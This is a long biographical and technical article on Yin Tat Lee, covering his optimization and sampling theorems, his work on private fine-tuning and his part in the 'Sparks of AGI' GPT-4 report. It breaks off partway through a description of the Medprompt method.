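# Yin Tat Lee: from optimization theory to language models

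## Career, collaborators and awards

Yin Tat Lee is a computer scientist at OpenAI and an associate professor at the University of Washington. He first became known for his work in theoretical computer science, where he and his co-authors found faster algorithms for some of the field's oldest problems. Since 2023, his papers on language models have brought him to the attention of a wider public. He co-wrote "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 report on a Microsoft team's experiments with GPT-4, with thirteen others, and he worked on Microsoft's Phi series of small models.

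Lee's original subject, optimization, is the search for the choice that minimizes a cost function, a formula that scores each option. In an example from the MIT News article *Faster optimization*, the cost function for a car's design might penalize weight and drag and reward legroom. In general, such problems can be very hard because a search can settle in a dip that is not the lowest one. Convex problems are easier because the function is bowl-shaped and the region of allowed choices has no dents, so any local minimum is the global one. A linear program is a convex problem in which the cost function and constraints are linear, such as deciding how much of each product to make in a factory with limited stocks of material.

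Lee has also worked on sampling, which means drawing random points from a given probability distribution, usually one in many dimensions. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which also lets it produce text. Training one is also an optimization problem, because it means adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. But the function being optimized is not convex, and the guarantees in Lee's theorems do not apply to it.

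### Posts in Washington, at Microsoft and at OpenAI

Lee received a bachelor's degree from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 2012 and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016, according to *LEE Yin Tat*, an entry on CUHK's mathematics pages. Jonathan Kelner advised him at MIT, where he was a graduate student in mathematics, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yin Tat Lee*. His thesis was titled *Faster Algorithms for Convex and Combinatorial Optimization*. Combinatorial problems involve separate choices, such as which links of a network to use. Researchers had tended to study continuous and combinatorial problems separately, but Lee's thesis treated them together. The University of Washington's computer science department, the Paul G. Allen School, highlighted this step in *Yin Tat Lee and Thomas Rothvoss honored for significant contributions*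 (2018).

The department, then called UW CSE, had hired him before he took up any post elsewhere. According to its announcement, he would finish the doctorate, spend one year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in nearby Redmond, and then start teaching. The Allen School's table of faculty arrivals and departures lists his start date as September 2017. He was still an assistant professor in February 2020, when the University of Washington announced that year's Sloan fellows, and has since become an associate professor.

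Lee was also affiliated with Microsoft through much of this period. The company awarded him a fellowship in 2019, after his postdoctoral year. In 2020 the Allen School described him as a professor and a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research, and by November 2024 Microsoft's page *Yin Tat Lee* listed him as a principal researcher. He seems to have kept his university post throughout. The Allen School's table shows when professors leave or drop to half time because of a long engagement with a company, as Dieter Fox did for NVIDIA and Siddhartha Srinivasa for Amazon and Cruise. As of November 2025 it had no such entry for Lee. Many readers of the GPT-4 report will remember him as "at Microsoft", which was accurate for the time but incomplete.

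No public announcement gives the date of Lee's move to OpenAI, but the best estimate is between late 2024 and the summer of 2025. If Microsoft kept its page up to date, he moved no earlier than November 2024. He probably moved before OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025), because he lists it among the models he has contributed to, alongside Phi-1 to Phi-4, and people usually contribute to a model before its release.

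The technical report on Phi-4, from December 2024, lists Lee among its Microsoft authors, but this doesn't establish where he was working that month, because author lists can lag behind job changes. The report also lists Sébastien Bubeck, the first author of the GPT-4 report, who had probably left Microsoft by then. The Decoder, a news site, reported Bubeck's departure for OpenAI in an item that also mentioned the recent exits of several OpenAI executives, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The blogger Sean Goedecke dates Bubeck's move to the end of 2024. No source connects Lee's move with Bubeck's, though the order of events makes a connection easy to imagine. Microsoft said Bubeck left because he wanted to continue his work toward artificial general intelligence, but Lee has given no public reason for his own move.

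His part in GPT-5 is equally undocumented. Lee's *Awarded Papers*, the publication list on his website, includes the "GPT-5 System Card", in which OpenAI described the model and its safety testing. The entry has "with OpenAI" in place of co-authors' names, and OpenAI is the only author in the citation. Lee's role does not appear in the entry or in public accounts of his career, so one can credit him with a contribution to GPT-5 but not with any particular component, training method or safety decision.

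It is unclear whether Lee is still a professor at the University of Washington. In November 2026, the website of the university's theory group, CS Theory @ UW, listed him under "Affiliated Researchers" rather than "Faculty" and gave OpenAI as his employer. This suggests only weakly that he has left the professorship, because the same heading includes Simon Du, Kevin Jamieson and Sewoong Oh. All three joined the Allen School's regular faculty, and the school's table, as of late 2025, shows no departure for any of them. The heading seems to be for people outside the core theory group, whatever their post.

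The Allen School's other lists suggest that Yin Tat Lee probably still holds his associate professorship while working at OpenAI. In July 2026 its *Faculty Honors & Awards* page noted "now at OpenAI" beside James R. Lee, another theorist in the department, but not beside Yin Tat Lee. In August 2026 he was also missing from the school's *Affiliate Faculty* list, where professors who have left for industry usually appear. His absence there is weak evidence because the list was out of date and still placed Bubeck at Microsoft Research. It is unclear whether Yin Tat Lee is on leave or how much he teaches.

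### Prizes and fellowships

In 2014, within about two years of his first degree, Lee won prizes at two of the leading conferences where theoretical computer scientists publish their main results. In January the Symposium on Discrete Algorithms (SODA) gave a best paper award to Lee, Kelner, Lorenzo Orecchia and Aaron Sidford for a paper on maximum flow, the most that can go from one point of a network to another without exceeding any link's capacity. In October the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS) gave Lee and Sidford's paper on linear programs both the best paper award and the Machtey Award, which is for papers written solely by students.

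A FOCS prize is an expert judgment of a result's importance, made within a few months of its submission. The FOCS 2014 *Foreword*, by the committee's chair, Boaz Barak, explains that the committee chose 68 papers from 273 submissions. Its members and outside reviewers read the proofs of many of them, but by long-standing convention the conference did not formally referee the papers and expected longer versions to follow in journals.

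Lee, Sidford and Sam Chiu-wai Wong had a paper at FOCS 2015 on cutting plane methods, which solve convex problems by slicing away regions that cannot contain the answer. According to FOCS's *Best Paper Awards*, they shared the Machtey Award for best student paper with Mika Göös, and the best paper award went to Benjamin Rossman, Rocco Servedio and Li-Yang Tan. Lee's own list also has a student award, as did MIT News at the time and the Allen School in 2018. The Allen School's 2020 article on Lee's Packard Fellowship mistakenly credited the three with a best paper award. Lee's only best paper award at FOCS is from 2014.

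His thesis won two more prizes. In 2016, MIT gave it the George M. Sprowls Award for the best doctoral thesis in computer science, which is a little unusual for a mathematics student. The Mathematical Optimization Society's *A.W. Tucker Prize* page lists Lee as the 2018 winner of that prize, which is for the best optimization thesis of the previous three years. He received it that July in Bordeaux, at a congress the field holds every three years.

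Within a year of arriving in Seattle, Lee had a CAREER Award, a grant from the US National Science Foundation for his work on faster algorithms for convex problems and on how those algorithms relate to the geometry of convex shapes. He was also a co-principal investigator of the university's Algorithmic Foundations of Data Science Institute, which the foundation supported with $1.5 million. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) had accepted six papers he co-authored, which the Allen School called a record for one researcher in one year.

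In December 2018 Lee won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, with Kevin Scaman, Francis Bach, Bubeck and Laurent Massoulié. They studied how a network of computers, each holding part of the data, can minimize a convex function together when they must divide their time between communication and computation. An earlier analysis of this trade-off had covered smooth functions that curve upward everywhere. They extended the theory to functions with kinks and gave two new algorithms for them.

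Three fellowships followed in two years:

- **Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship, 2019.** Microsoft chose five early-career researchers from North American universities and gave each $100,000 a year for two years without restrictions, as the Allen School reported in *Yin Tat Lee receives Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship*.
- **Sloan Research Fellowship, February 2020.** The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gives these to early-career scientists in the United States and Canada whom their peers nominate and judge. The Allen School's *Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Yin Tat Lee named 2020 Sloan Research Fellows* (2020) covers his award together with that of a colleague who works on natural language processing.
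- **Packard Fellowship, 2020.** This is the largest of the three, at $875,000 over five years. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation picked 20 researchers from all of science and engineering that year, and Lee was one of two in computer and information sciences.

All of these honors are for theory or early promise in it. The most recent dates from 2020, three years before his first well-known paper on language models, so they are not evidence about the quality of that later work.

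When Lee accepted the Microsoft fellowship, he told the company that theoretical computer scientists are like particle physicists, except that they study the limits of computation instead of the limits of physics. He said the work looks impractical from outside, but that he was often surprised by how much ideas meant for problems decades or centuries old could help with modern ones.

### Collaborators

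Almost all of Lee's publications have co-authors; the thesis is the main exception. Lee's most important collaborator in the MIT years was Sidford, then a graduate student in electrical engineering, who co-wrote all three of the early prize-winning papers. Like Lee, Sidford went on to Microsoft Research, at its New England laboratory. Lee's regular collaborator on sampling and the geometry behind it was Santosh Vempala. They published together at FOCS in 2017 and at STOC in 2018, and wrote a survey of one of the area's central conjectures.

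Their FOCS paper, "Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Hyperplane Conjecture", relies on a technique that Ronen Eldan invented. Eldan, Bubeck and Lee had already presented a method for bandit convex optimization at STOC 2017. In that problem, an algorithm has to minimize a convex function while learning only its value at each point it tries. Bubeck taught at Princeton before spending a decade at Microsoft Research, and he wrote a textbook on convex optimization, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. He and Lee worked together again in 2018 on the NeurIPS paper and on a STOC paper about the k-server problem, the problem of sending a fixed number of servers to requests without knowing where the next request will be. Yuanzhi Li had also written optimization papers with Lee by that year.

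Bubeck, Eldan, Lee and Li are all listed on the GPT-4 report of March 2023, on "Textbooks Are All You Need", which introduced the first Phi model three months later, and on the reports for Phi-3 and Phi-4. The teams were much larger, and the Phi-3 report alone has dozens of authors. Still, a group of people who had proved theorems together for years was at the center of this work from the start, which helps to explain how a specialist in linear programs came to be on it. It is not clear from this who wrote or argued for what.

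Two of Yin Tat Lee's co-authors are also named Lee. Peter Lee is a co-author of the GPT-4 report. James R. Lee worked on the k-server paper and on Phi-3 and Phi-4, served on the committee that honored Yin Tat Lee's paper at FOCS 2014, and later became his colleague in Seattle and then at OpenAI. In the Allen School's article on the Packard Fellowship, James Lee called him "a revolutionary figure in convex optimization." James Lee knows the work well but is not a neutral judge of it.

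Lee continued to work on theory after he took up language models. He published theoretical papers in 2023 and 2024, including one at SODA, one at STOC and one in the journal *Mathematical Programming*, all in 2024. The SODA paper, on convex functions whose minimum lies at a point with whole-number coordinates, continued research that had won Haotian Jiang a student prize in 2021. Jiang completed his doctorate under Lee in 2022 and is now at the University of Chicago.

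Two other papers relate to both fields. In 2024 Lee and eleven co-authors described a method for using language models to write synthetic training text under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data. In April 2025, around the time of his move to OpenAI, he and six co-authors posted a method for training a model on many machines at once. Two of them, Russell Hewett and Philipp Witte, had worked with him on Phi-3, and a third, Man-Chung Yue, on the *Mathematical Programming* paper.

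## Faster algorithms for optimization and sampling

Lee's most celebrated theorem concerns the number of steps an interior point method needs to solve a linear program. The constraints of a linear program enclose a region with flat walls, and an optimal solution lies at one of its corners. The older simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, whereas an interior point method approaches an optimal solution through the inside of the region.

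### How an interior point method works

The method needs some way to stay off the walls, and a barrier function provides it. This is a function that is moderate in the middle of the region and rises to infinity at the edge. James Renegar's method of 1988, the foundation for many later ones, uses the logarithmic barrier. For each constraint it takes the slack, meaning how far the current point is from breaking that constraint, and adds up the negative logarithms of all the slacks. The method then minimizes

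t × cost − (log slack₁ + log slack₂ + … + log slackₘ)

where m is the number of constraints and t sets the balance between the two parts. When t is small, the barrier dominates and the minimum lies well inside the region. As t grows, the cost matters more and the minimum moves toward the optimum. The curve it traces is the central path.

In each round the algorithm raises t a little, which leaves the current point slightly off the path, and then corrects the error with a Newton step, which approximates the function near the current point by a quadratic bowl and moves to the bowl's lowest point. Finding that point requires solving a system of linear equations, AᵀDAz = y, where each row of A holds the coefficients of one constraint and the diagonal matrix D gives the most weight to the constraints whose boundaries are nearest. Solving this system takes nearly all of the computation in a round.

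If t rises too fast, the Newton step fails. The safe rate depends on the barrier's self-concordance parameter ν, which limits how steep the barrier can be relative to its curvature. *A Matrix Lee–Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (Zhao Song and Ruizhe Zhang, 2026) gives the standard calculation. Each round can multiply t by roughly 1 + 1/√ν, and the remaining error is at most ν/t, so the method needs about √ν rounds, times a logarithm that depends on the desired accuracy. The logarithmic barrier has ν = m, which gives Renegar's factor of √m.

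### The Lee–Sidford barrier

√m is a flawed measure of difficulty because it depends on how the problem is written. Writing one constraint a thousand times leaves the region unchanged, but it raises m by 999 and makes the logarithmic barrier push away from that constraint's boundary a thousand times as hard. A better measure is the rank of A, the number of linearly independent constraint directions, which is never more than the number of variables.

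Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski proved in 1994 that every convex region has a "universal" barrier whose parameter depends only on the dimension, so about √rank rounds are enough. But computing that barrier is harder than solving the linear program. *Solving Linear Programs with Õ(√rank) Linear System Solves* (Lee and Sidford, 2019), the journal version of their prize-winning 2014 paper, gives an algorithm that needs about √rank rounds, each requiring about as much computation as one of Renegar's.

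Their method multiplies each constraint's logarithm by a weight. The weights are variants of Lewis weights, which build on leverage scores. A row of a matrix has leverage 1 if no combination of the other rows can reproduce it, and leverage close to 0 if many others nearly do. Lewis weights are defined so that rescaling every row by a certain power of its weight makes each row's leverage in the rescaled matrix equal its weight. They add up to the matrix's rank, and a thousand copies of one constraint have a total weight of at most 1. The method first divides each row by its slack, so the weights change as the point moves and the algorithm has to keep updating them.

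Take a program with 1,000,000 constraints and rank 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the main methods compare as follows.

| Method | Rounds | In the example | Main work in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmarkar, 1984 | m | 1,000,000 | one linear system |
| Renegar, 1988 | √m | 1,000 | one linear system |
| Vaidya, 1989 | (m × rank)^(1/4) | about 316 | inverting a matrix |
| Nesterov and Nemirovski, 1994 | √rank | 100 | computing a volume |
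| Lee and Sidford, 2014 | √rank | 100 | a few linear systems |

The method in the last row uses fewer rounds without making each one harder, at least up to logarithmic factors. Before 2014, it seemed that reducing the number of rounds always made each one harder.

The same paper applies its algorithm to maximum flow, where each link of a network has a lower and an upper limit on its flow. For programs with two-sided limits, the standard theory implies that any barrier has a parameter of order m, but Lee and Sidford's algorithm needs fewer rounds than that would suggest. For a network with V nodes and E links, it runs in about E√V time. The previous record, set by Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao in 1998, was about E times the smaller of √E and V^(2/3). With 10,000 nodes and 50 million links, the factor multiplying E falls from about 464 to 100.

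Later work built on the barrier. In two papers, from 2020 and 2021, Lee and his co-authors showed that when constraints far outnumber variables and the data are dense, a linear program can be solved in nearly linear time, roughly proportional to the size of the input. In October 2026 Song and Ruizhe Zhang extended the barrier to semidefinite programs, in which the unknown is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Whether this could be done had been an open question since at least 2022. The extension is difficult because the weights become matrices, and the order of matrix multiplication matters, so the calculus that Lee and Sidford used no longer works. For n-by-n matrices and about √n constraints, the new method cuts the time from n³ to n^2.75.

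### Linear programs in matrix multiplication time

When the number of independent constraints is close to the number of variables n, √rank is no better than √n. The fastest method at the time took √n rounds of about n² operations each, or about n^2.5 in total, and nobody had improved on that exponent since Pravin Vaidya's work in 1989. Most attempts tried to reduce the number of rounds. *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (Cohen, Lee and Song, 2018) kept the √n rounds and made each one faster.

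They work with the linear program and its dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Each variable xᵢ is paired with a variable sᵢ in the dual. At the optimum every product xᵢsᵢ is zero, and on the central path all the products are equal, so the algorithm shrinks them together, by a factor of about 1 − 1/√n per step. Each step requires multiplying a vector by an n-by-n projection matrix, which is slow because the multiplication alone takes n² operations and the matrix changes as the point moves.

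To reduce the first computation, the algorithm picks about √n of the n coordinates of the step at random and sets the rest to zero. It divides each chosen coordinate by the probability of choosing it, so the step is correct on average. Because the resulting vector is mostly zeros, multiplying by it takes only about n^1.5 operations.

The algorithm reduces the second source of work by reusing the projection matrix across rounds. The matrix depends on the ratios xᵢ/sᵢ, and one computed for slightly outdated ratios is good enough. If all the ratios drift slowly, the matrix needs rebuilding only after about √n rounds. If a few change quickly, the Woodbury identity, a classical formula, corrects the result for those few without recomputing the rest. The algorithm rebuilds the matrix only when enough ratios have drifted to make it worthwhile. The drawback is that the random steps keep each product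 only within about 10% of its target, which is looser than earlier analyses allowed, and much of the proof is devoted to showing that the method still converges.

The total time is about n^ω + n^(2.5 − α/2) + n^(2 + 1/6). Here ω is the smallest exponent for which two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω time, and α measures how wide a thin matrix can be before multiplying by it takes noticeably more than n² time. In 2018 the best known values were about 2.38 for ω and 0.31 for α, so the first term was the largest and the total was about n^2.38. Cohen and colleagues called this a natural barrier because linear programs include systems of linear equations, and the fastest general method for solving those systems uses matrix multiplication.

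The known bounds on both constants have since changed substantially. Decades of refinements had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371 when an OpenAI model proved ω ≤ 9/4 in the autumn of 2026. Rafael Pass then gave an explicit construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). On November 24, OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean formalization, that ω is exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected it to be 2 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

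On its own, the new ω would have lowered the 2018 formula only to about n^2.34, because the second term would then have been the largest. But Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, showed that α is at least 1/2, and with that value the first two terms both become n^2.25. Doubling the size of a problem then multiplies the time by about 4.8, compared with 5.7 under the 1989 bound. For linear programs, n^2.25 may not be the best possible. Maier notes that problems whose times researchers state in terms of ω may have faster algorithms that avoid matrix multiplication.

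All of these times also depend on the desired accuracy or, for an exact answer, on the number of digits in the input. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm was still open in October 2026, according to *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026). The paper also recalls that, for some families of linear programs, no algorithm that follows a central path, as Lee's methods do, can be strongly polynomial. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI settled the question on November 24 with a strongly polynomial algorithm. Because of the limit on path-following methods, this algorithm must do more than follow a central path.

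### Approximate flows and cutting planes

Lee's first prize-winning paper, written with Kelner, Orecchia and Sidford in 2013, gave an almost-linear-time algorithm for approximate maximum flow in undirected networks, where each link carries flow either way. For a fixed error, such as 1%, the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of links. The algorithm starts with a routing scheme that handles any demand reasonably well, then improves the flow by a form of gradient descent. Jonah Sherman independently reached a similar bound the same year. In 2022, Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and four colleagues went further, finding an almost-linear-time algorithm for exact maximum flow in directed networks. Their algorithm is also an interior point method, with many steps that each take very little computation.

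The 2015 cutting plane method of Lee, Sidford and Wong repeatedly tests a point near the center of the region that remains. Each test gives a plane with the answer on one side, and the method discards the other side. With n variables, it needs about n tests, times a logarithmic factor. The hard part is choosing a good center quickly, and Lee, Sidford and Wong reduced the total overhead of doing so from about n^3.37 to nearly n³. Lee improved the logarithmic factors in 2020 with Haotian Jiang, Song and Wong. Cutting planes were the best choice for semidefinite programs with very few constraints until 2026. Song and Ruizhe Zhang's interior point method now matches them when the number of constraints is fixed, and beats them whenever that number grows with the size of the matrix.

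### Random points in convex bodies

The usual way to draw a random point from a high-dimensional convex body is a random walk. The algorithm starts somewhere inside, takes many small random steps, and stops when its position hardly depends on where it began. If the body were shaped like an hourglass, the walk could spend a very long time in one half before finding the neck. Convex bodies have no necks that narrow, but it is not obvious how bad their bottlenecks can be in thousands of dimensions.

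One can measure a bottleneck by cutting the body in two and dividing the area of the cut by the volume of the smaller piece; the best cut has the smallest ratio. Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that the best flat cut is within a constant factor of the best cut of any shape, whatever the number of dimensions (Zhang, 2026, *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*, Microsoft Research). A flat cut has a small ratio only when the body is long and thin, and rescaling the body fixes that. If the conjecture holds, no other bottlenecks remain after rescaling.

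By 2016 researchers had shown that the factor was at most about n^(1/3) in n dimensions. Lee and Vempala lowered this bound to about n^(1/4), which reduces it from about 22 to 10 when n is 10,000. They used Eldan's stochastic localization, which gradually multiplies the distribution by a random bell-shaped function until it is concentrated enough to have no bottleneck. If a cut still divides the mass fairly evenly at the end, it cannot have been a severe bottleneck at the start. The proof depends on how long the distribution keeps a reasonable shape, and Lee and Vempala found a better way to track its spread. Their bound implies that the ball walk, a standard random walk, needs about n^2.5 steps in a rescaled body if its starting point is already reasonably random.

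The bound stood for about four years, until Yuansi Chen used the same technique to show that the factor grows more slowly than any power of n. Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec then lowered the bound to a power of log n. Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang (2026) prove the conjecture in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, first posted on October 1, 2026 and revised on October 4. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) also prove it, in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, using a criterion from Song and Xinzhi Zhang as the crucial step. They credit those two with a slightly weaker bound, which still grows extremely slowly with n, and describe their own theorem as removing the remaining growth. It is hard to tell from the two papers who finished first.

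Bizeul and colleagues write that ChatGPT found most of the proofs and ideas in their paper, with one notable exception, and that they mostly worked to understand the proofs and explain them better. They also say that the problem poses little challenge for current AI tools given the progress of recent decades. Their history of that progress includes Lee and Vempala's bound.

With the conjecture proved, the ball walk needs about n² steps instead of n^2.5. In 10,000 dimensions, that is 100 million steps instead of 10 billion, again ignoring logarithms and constants. Even n² may be far from the best possible. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a result on "subpolynomial query complexity for log-concave sampling", a class that includes uniform sampling from convex bodies. Subpolynomial means growing more slowly than any fixed power. The title doesn't make clear whether the result covers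 the ball walk's setting.

### Is the theory useful?

When Microsoft gave Lee its fellowship in 2019, he said that theoretical computer science "often leads to important useful results," the Allen School reported. However, bounds like his ignore constants and logarithmic factors, which can be enormous.

The main theorem in the journal version of Lee and Sidford's paper multiplies √rank by the thirteenth power of log m. For a million constraints, that power is about 700 trillion, using natural logarithms, so the guarantee in the worked example is around 7 × 10^16 linear systems rather than 100. If the unstated constants are 1, the guarantee would beat Renegar's √m only for linear programs with more than 10^54 constraints, even at rank 1, and no one will ever solve one that large.

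This criticism is fair to the theorem as a prediction of speed but weaker against the method, because a guarantee is only an upper limit and the thirteenth power partly reflects how the proof handles its approximations. Lee and Sidford's separate theorem about the barrier has ν of order rank × log⁵ m, and Song and Ruizhe Zhang have reduced the log⁵ to log². With constants of 1, the example would take about 71,000 rounds under the older bound and 2,400 under the new one, which is still more than Renegar's 1,000. If the rank were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the new bound would give about 680 rounds, fewer than Renegar's. Each round on this barrier takes more computation than one of Renegar's, so this doesn't show that it would be faster on a real machine.

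The 2018 result has a different problem, since it relies on impractical matrix multiplication methods. With Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which people sometimes use, Cohen and colleagues get a running time of about n^2.807 instead of n^2.38. Maier says the 9/4 theorem also concerns operation counts for very large matrices and would not change practical computing.

Worst-case theory can also make a practical method look worse than it is. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, published on the same day as its strongly polynomial algorithm, shows that simplex methods that only move along edges from one exact corner to the next can't run in polynomial time in the worst case. Huiberts responds in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that real simplex software doesn't work that way. For example, it perturbs the constraints slightly, and she and her co-authors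 had already proved that a simplex method with such perturbations runs in polynomial time.

The best evidence for Lee's view comes from sampling. In 2022 he, Yunbum Kook, Ruoqi Shen and Vempala published "Sampling with Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a Constrained Space", which describes a program for drawing random points from regions with more than 100,000 dimensions. Systems biologists need such points to study metabolism, because the reaction rates a cell can sustain form a convex region with flat walls. On the largest published model of human metabolism, the team measured a thousandfold speedup over existing software. The team made this comparison itself, but the program's adoption into the COBRA Toolbox, a standard package in the field, is a good sign. The sampler's central idea comes from interior point methods. It measures distance with a barrier function, so its steps adapt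 as it nears a wall. It does not need the KLS conjecture, which was still unproved when the program came out.

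## The move to language models and the claim about GPT-4

Lee was already working on language models before GPT-4, on the problem of keeping their training data private. A model trained on emails or medical notes can reproduce pieces of them, and differential privacy limits this risk by adding randomness. Its definition compares what an algorithm M does on two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

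Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, M is almost equally likely to give any particular answer with either version of the person's data, so the answer reveals little about that person.

### Private optimization and private fine-tuning

Suppose a company wants to choose the settings x that minimize F(x), the average loss over its n users. Publishing the exact minimizer could reveal information about a user, because it shifts when one user's data change. The exponential mechanism, introduced in 2007, instead draws x at random with probability proportional to exp(−kF(x)). Settings with lower loss are more likely to be drawn, and a larger k gives more accuracy but less privacy. This turns private optimization into a sampling problem, of a kind Lee had studied for years when F is convex.

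Most researchers nevertheless preferred noisy gradient descent, which moves downhill in small steps and adds random noise to each. In d dimensions its error grew as √d, while the known bound for the exponential mechanism grew as d. With 10,000 dimensions, the two differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithms, though part of the gap came from the older analysis requiring δ = 0.

Gopi, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*, closed the gap by adding a quadratic term to F so that its graph curves upward everywhere. The sampling distribution becomes exp(−k(F(x) + μ‖x‖²/2)). For suitable k and μ, the expected error is at most 2GD√(d log(1/δ))/(εn), where D is the width of the allowed region and G limits how much two users' losses can differ in slope. No private method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The privacy proof relies on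 the distribution having no bottlenecks, the same property that makes random walks fast. They also gave a sampler that, in typical settings, evaluates individual users' losses about n² times, compared with about n⁴d or nd³ for the best earlier samplers.

Those theorems require convexity, which language models lack, so *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021), which Lee had co-written a few months earlier, used noisy gradient descent. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a huge public collection of text and trains it further on a small data set for one task. Private training caps each example's influence on an update and then adds noise. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a serious problem for models with hundreds of millions of them.

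They solved this by freezing the original model and training only a small add-on. In one version, each large weight matrix gets a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer numbers to learn. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-Large scored 87.8% with private training and 90.2% without it. Across four tasks, the averages were 90.3% with private training and 93.4% without it, and the private version trained less than 1% of the parameters. Private training also lowered the scores of larger models less. On MNLI, the drop was 4.1 points for the smaller RoBERTa-Base and 2.4 for RoBERTa-Large. This surprised the team, because more parameters usually mean more noise.

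The privacy guarantee is weaker than those scores might suggest. With ε = 6.7, one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 800, which is far from "almost equally likely". That is the worst case, and real attacks may reveal much less. The guarantee also doesn't cover personal information in the original public text. Researchers were still building on the approach in 2025, when *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* described private fine-tuning as a promising defense against attacks that extract training data.

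### The March 2023 report

In 2022 Microsoft researchers began experimenting with GPT-4, which OpenAI was still developing. The following March, fourteen of them, including Lee, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page report. They argued that GPT-4 belonged to a new group of language models with more general intelligence than earlier AI, and that one could reasonably see it as an early, incomplete version of AGI. WinBuzzer (2023) quotes their central claim, that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence". They based this claim on the model's reasoning and creativity, the range of subjects it knew and the variety of tasks it could do.

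"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Lee and his coauthors did not mean that GPT-4 could do everything a person can.

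The authors devised most of the tests themselves. A New York Times story carried by the Deccan Herald describes several. They asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested laying the eggs in three rows on the book and resting the laptop on top. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, a program that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes, and a letter in Gandhi's voice supporting an electron for US president.

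The report also described serious limits in GPT-4, which made arithmetic mistakes and invented facts. The model was poor at tasks that require planning ahead, which the authors linked to its producing text one word at a time, and it could not learn from experience in a lasting way. Ece Kamar, one of the fourteen authors, acknowledged to the press that its behavior could be inconsistent.

Yin Tat Lee presented this work on August 14, 2023, in the first talk of a workshop at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, according to the program on the blog Nuit Blanche (2023). Bob Carpenter, who also spoke there, recalls the talk in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023). He found it interesting that Lee's group had treated GPT-4 as an evolving black box, studying its answers from outside while the system kept changing. Carpenter concluded from this and other talks that the field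 needed much better evaluation methods, though Lee may not share that view. The talk presented the group's work under the group's title, and Lee does not seem to have published an essay or interview giving his own view of AGI.

### Could anyone check it?

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the authors called their approach subjective and informal and conceded that it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. An essay in ACM Queue compared the idea that GPT-4 is early AGI with what Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, a name that refers to islanders who built replica landing strips in the hope that supply planes would return.

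Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, titled his response "The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?", according to his archive at Communications of the ACM. He objected that without access to the training data, scientists could not seriously test the central claim and had to take it on faith.

The authors used an informal method because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and had to assume that it included every existing benchmark. They thought new tasks would be more informative than standard scores. Bubeck and Peter Lee told the Times that they had been unsure how to describe the model's behavior and chose the title "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture other researchers' imagination.

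That explanation partly supports Sap's point about publicity, but it doesn't discredit the tests. The critics' objection about access is harder to answer, and they were right. The team had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. If an outsider repeated a test and GPT-4 failed, the difference between versions could be the reason. Readers could judge the published examples but could not find out how often GPT-4 succeeded or how many attempts each example took.

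### Ability or memory?

The unicorn drawing is one of the report's better arguments against simple memorization. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a unicorn. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, and GPT-4 put the horn back. This is hard to do without some connection between the code and the picture, but it is still one example, and the researchers chose it.

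A more systematic test came in November 2023, with Yin Tat Lee as one of three joint first authors. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, asked whether better prompts alone could lift GPT-4 above models that specialize in medicine. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

- **Similar examples.** For each exam question, it finds the five most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt with their answers.
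- **Written reasoning.** GPT-4 writes the reasoning for those examples in advance. The method discards any example where GPT-4 reaches the wrong answer.
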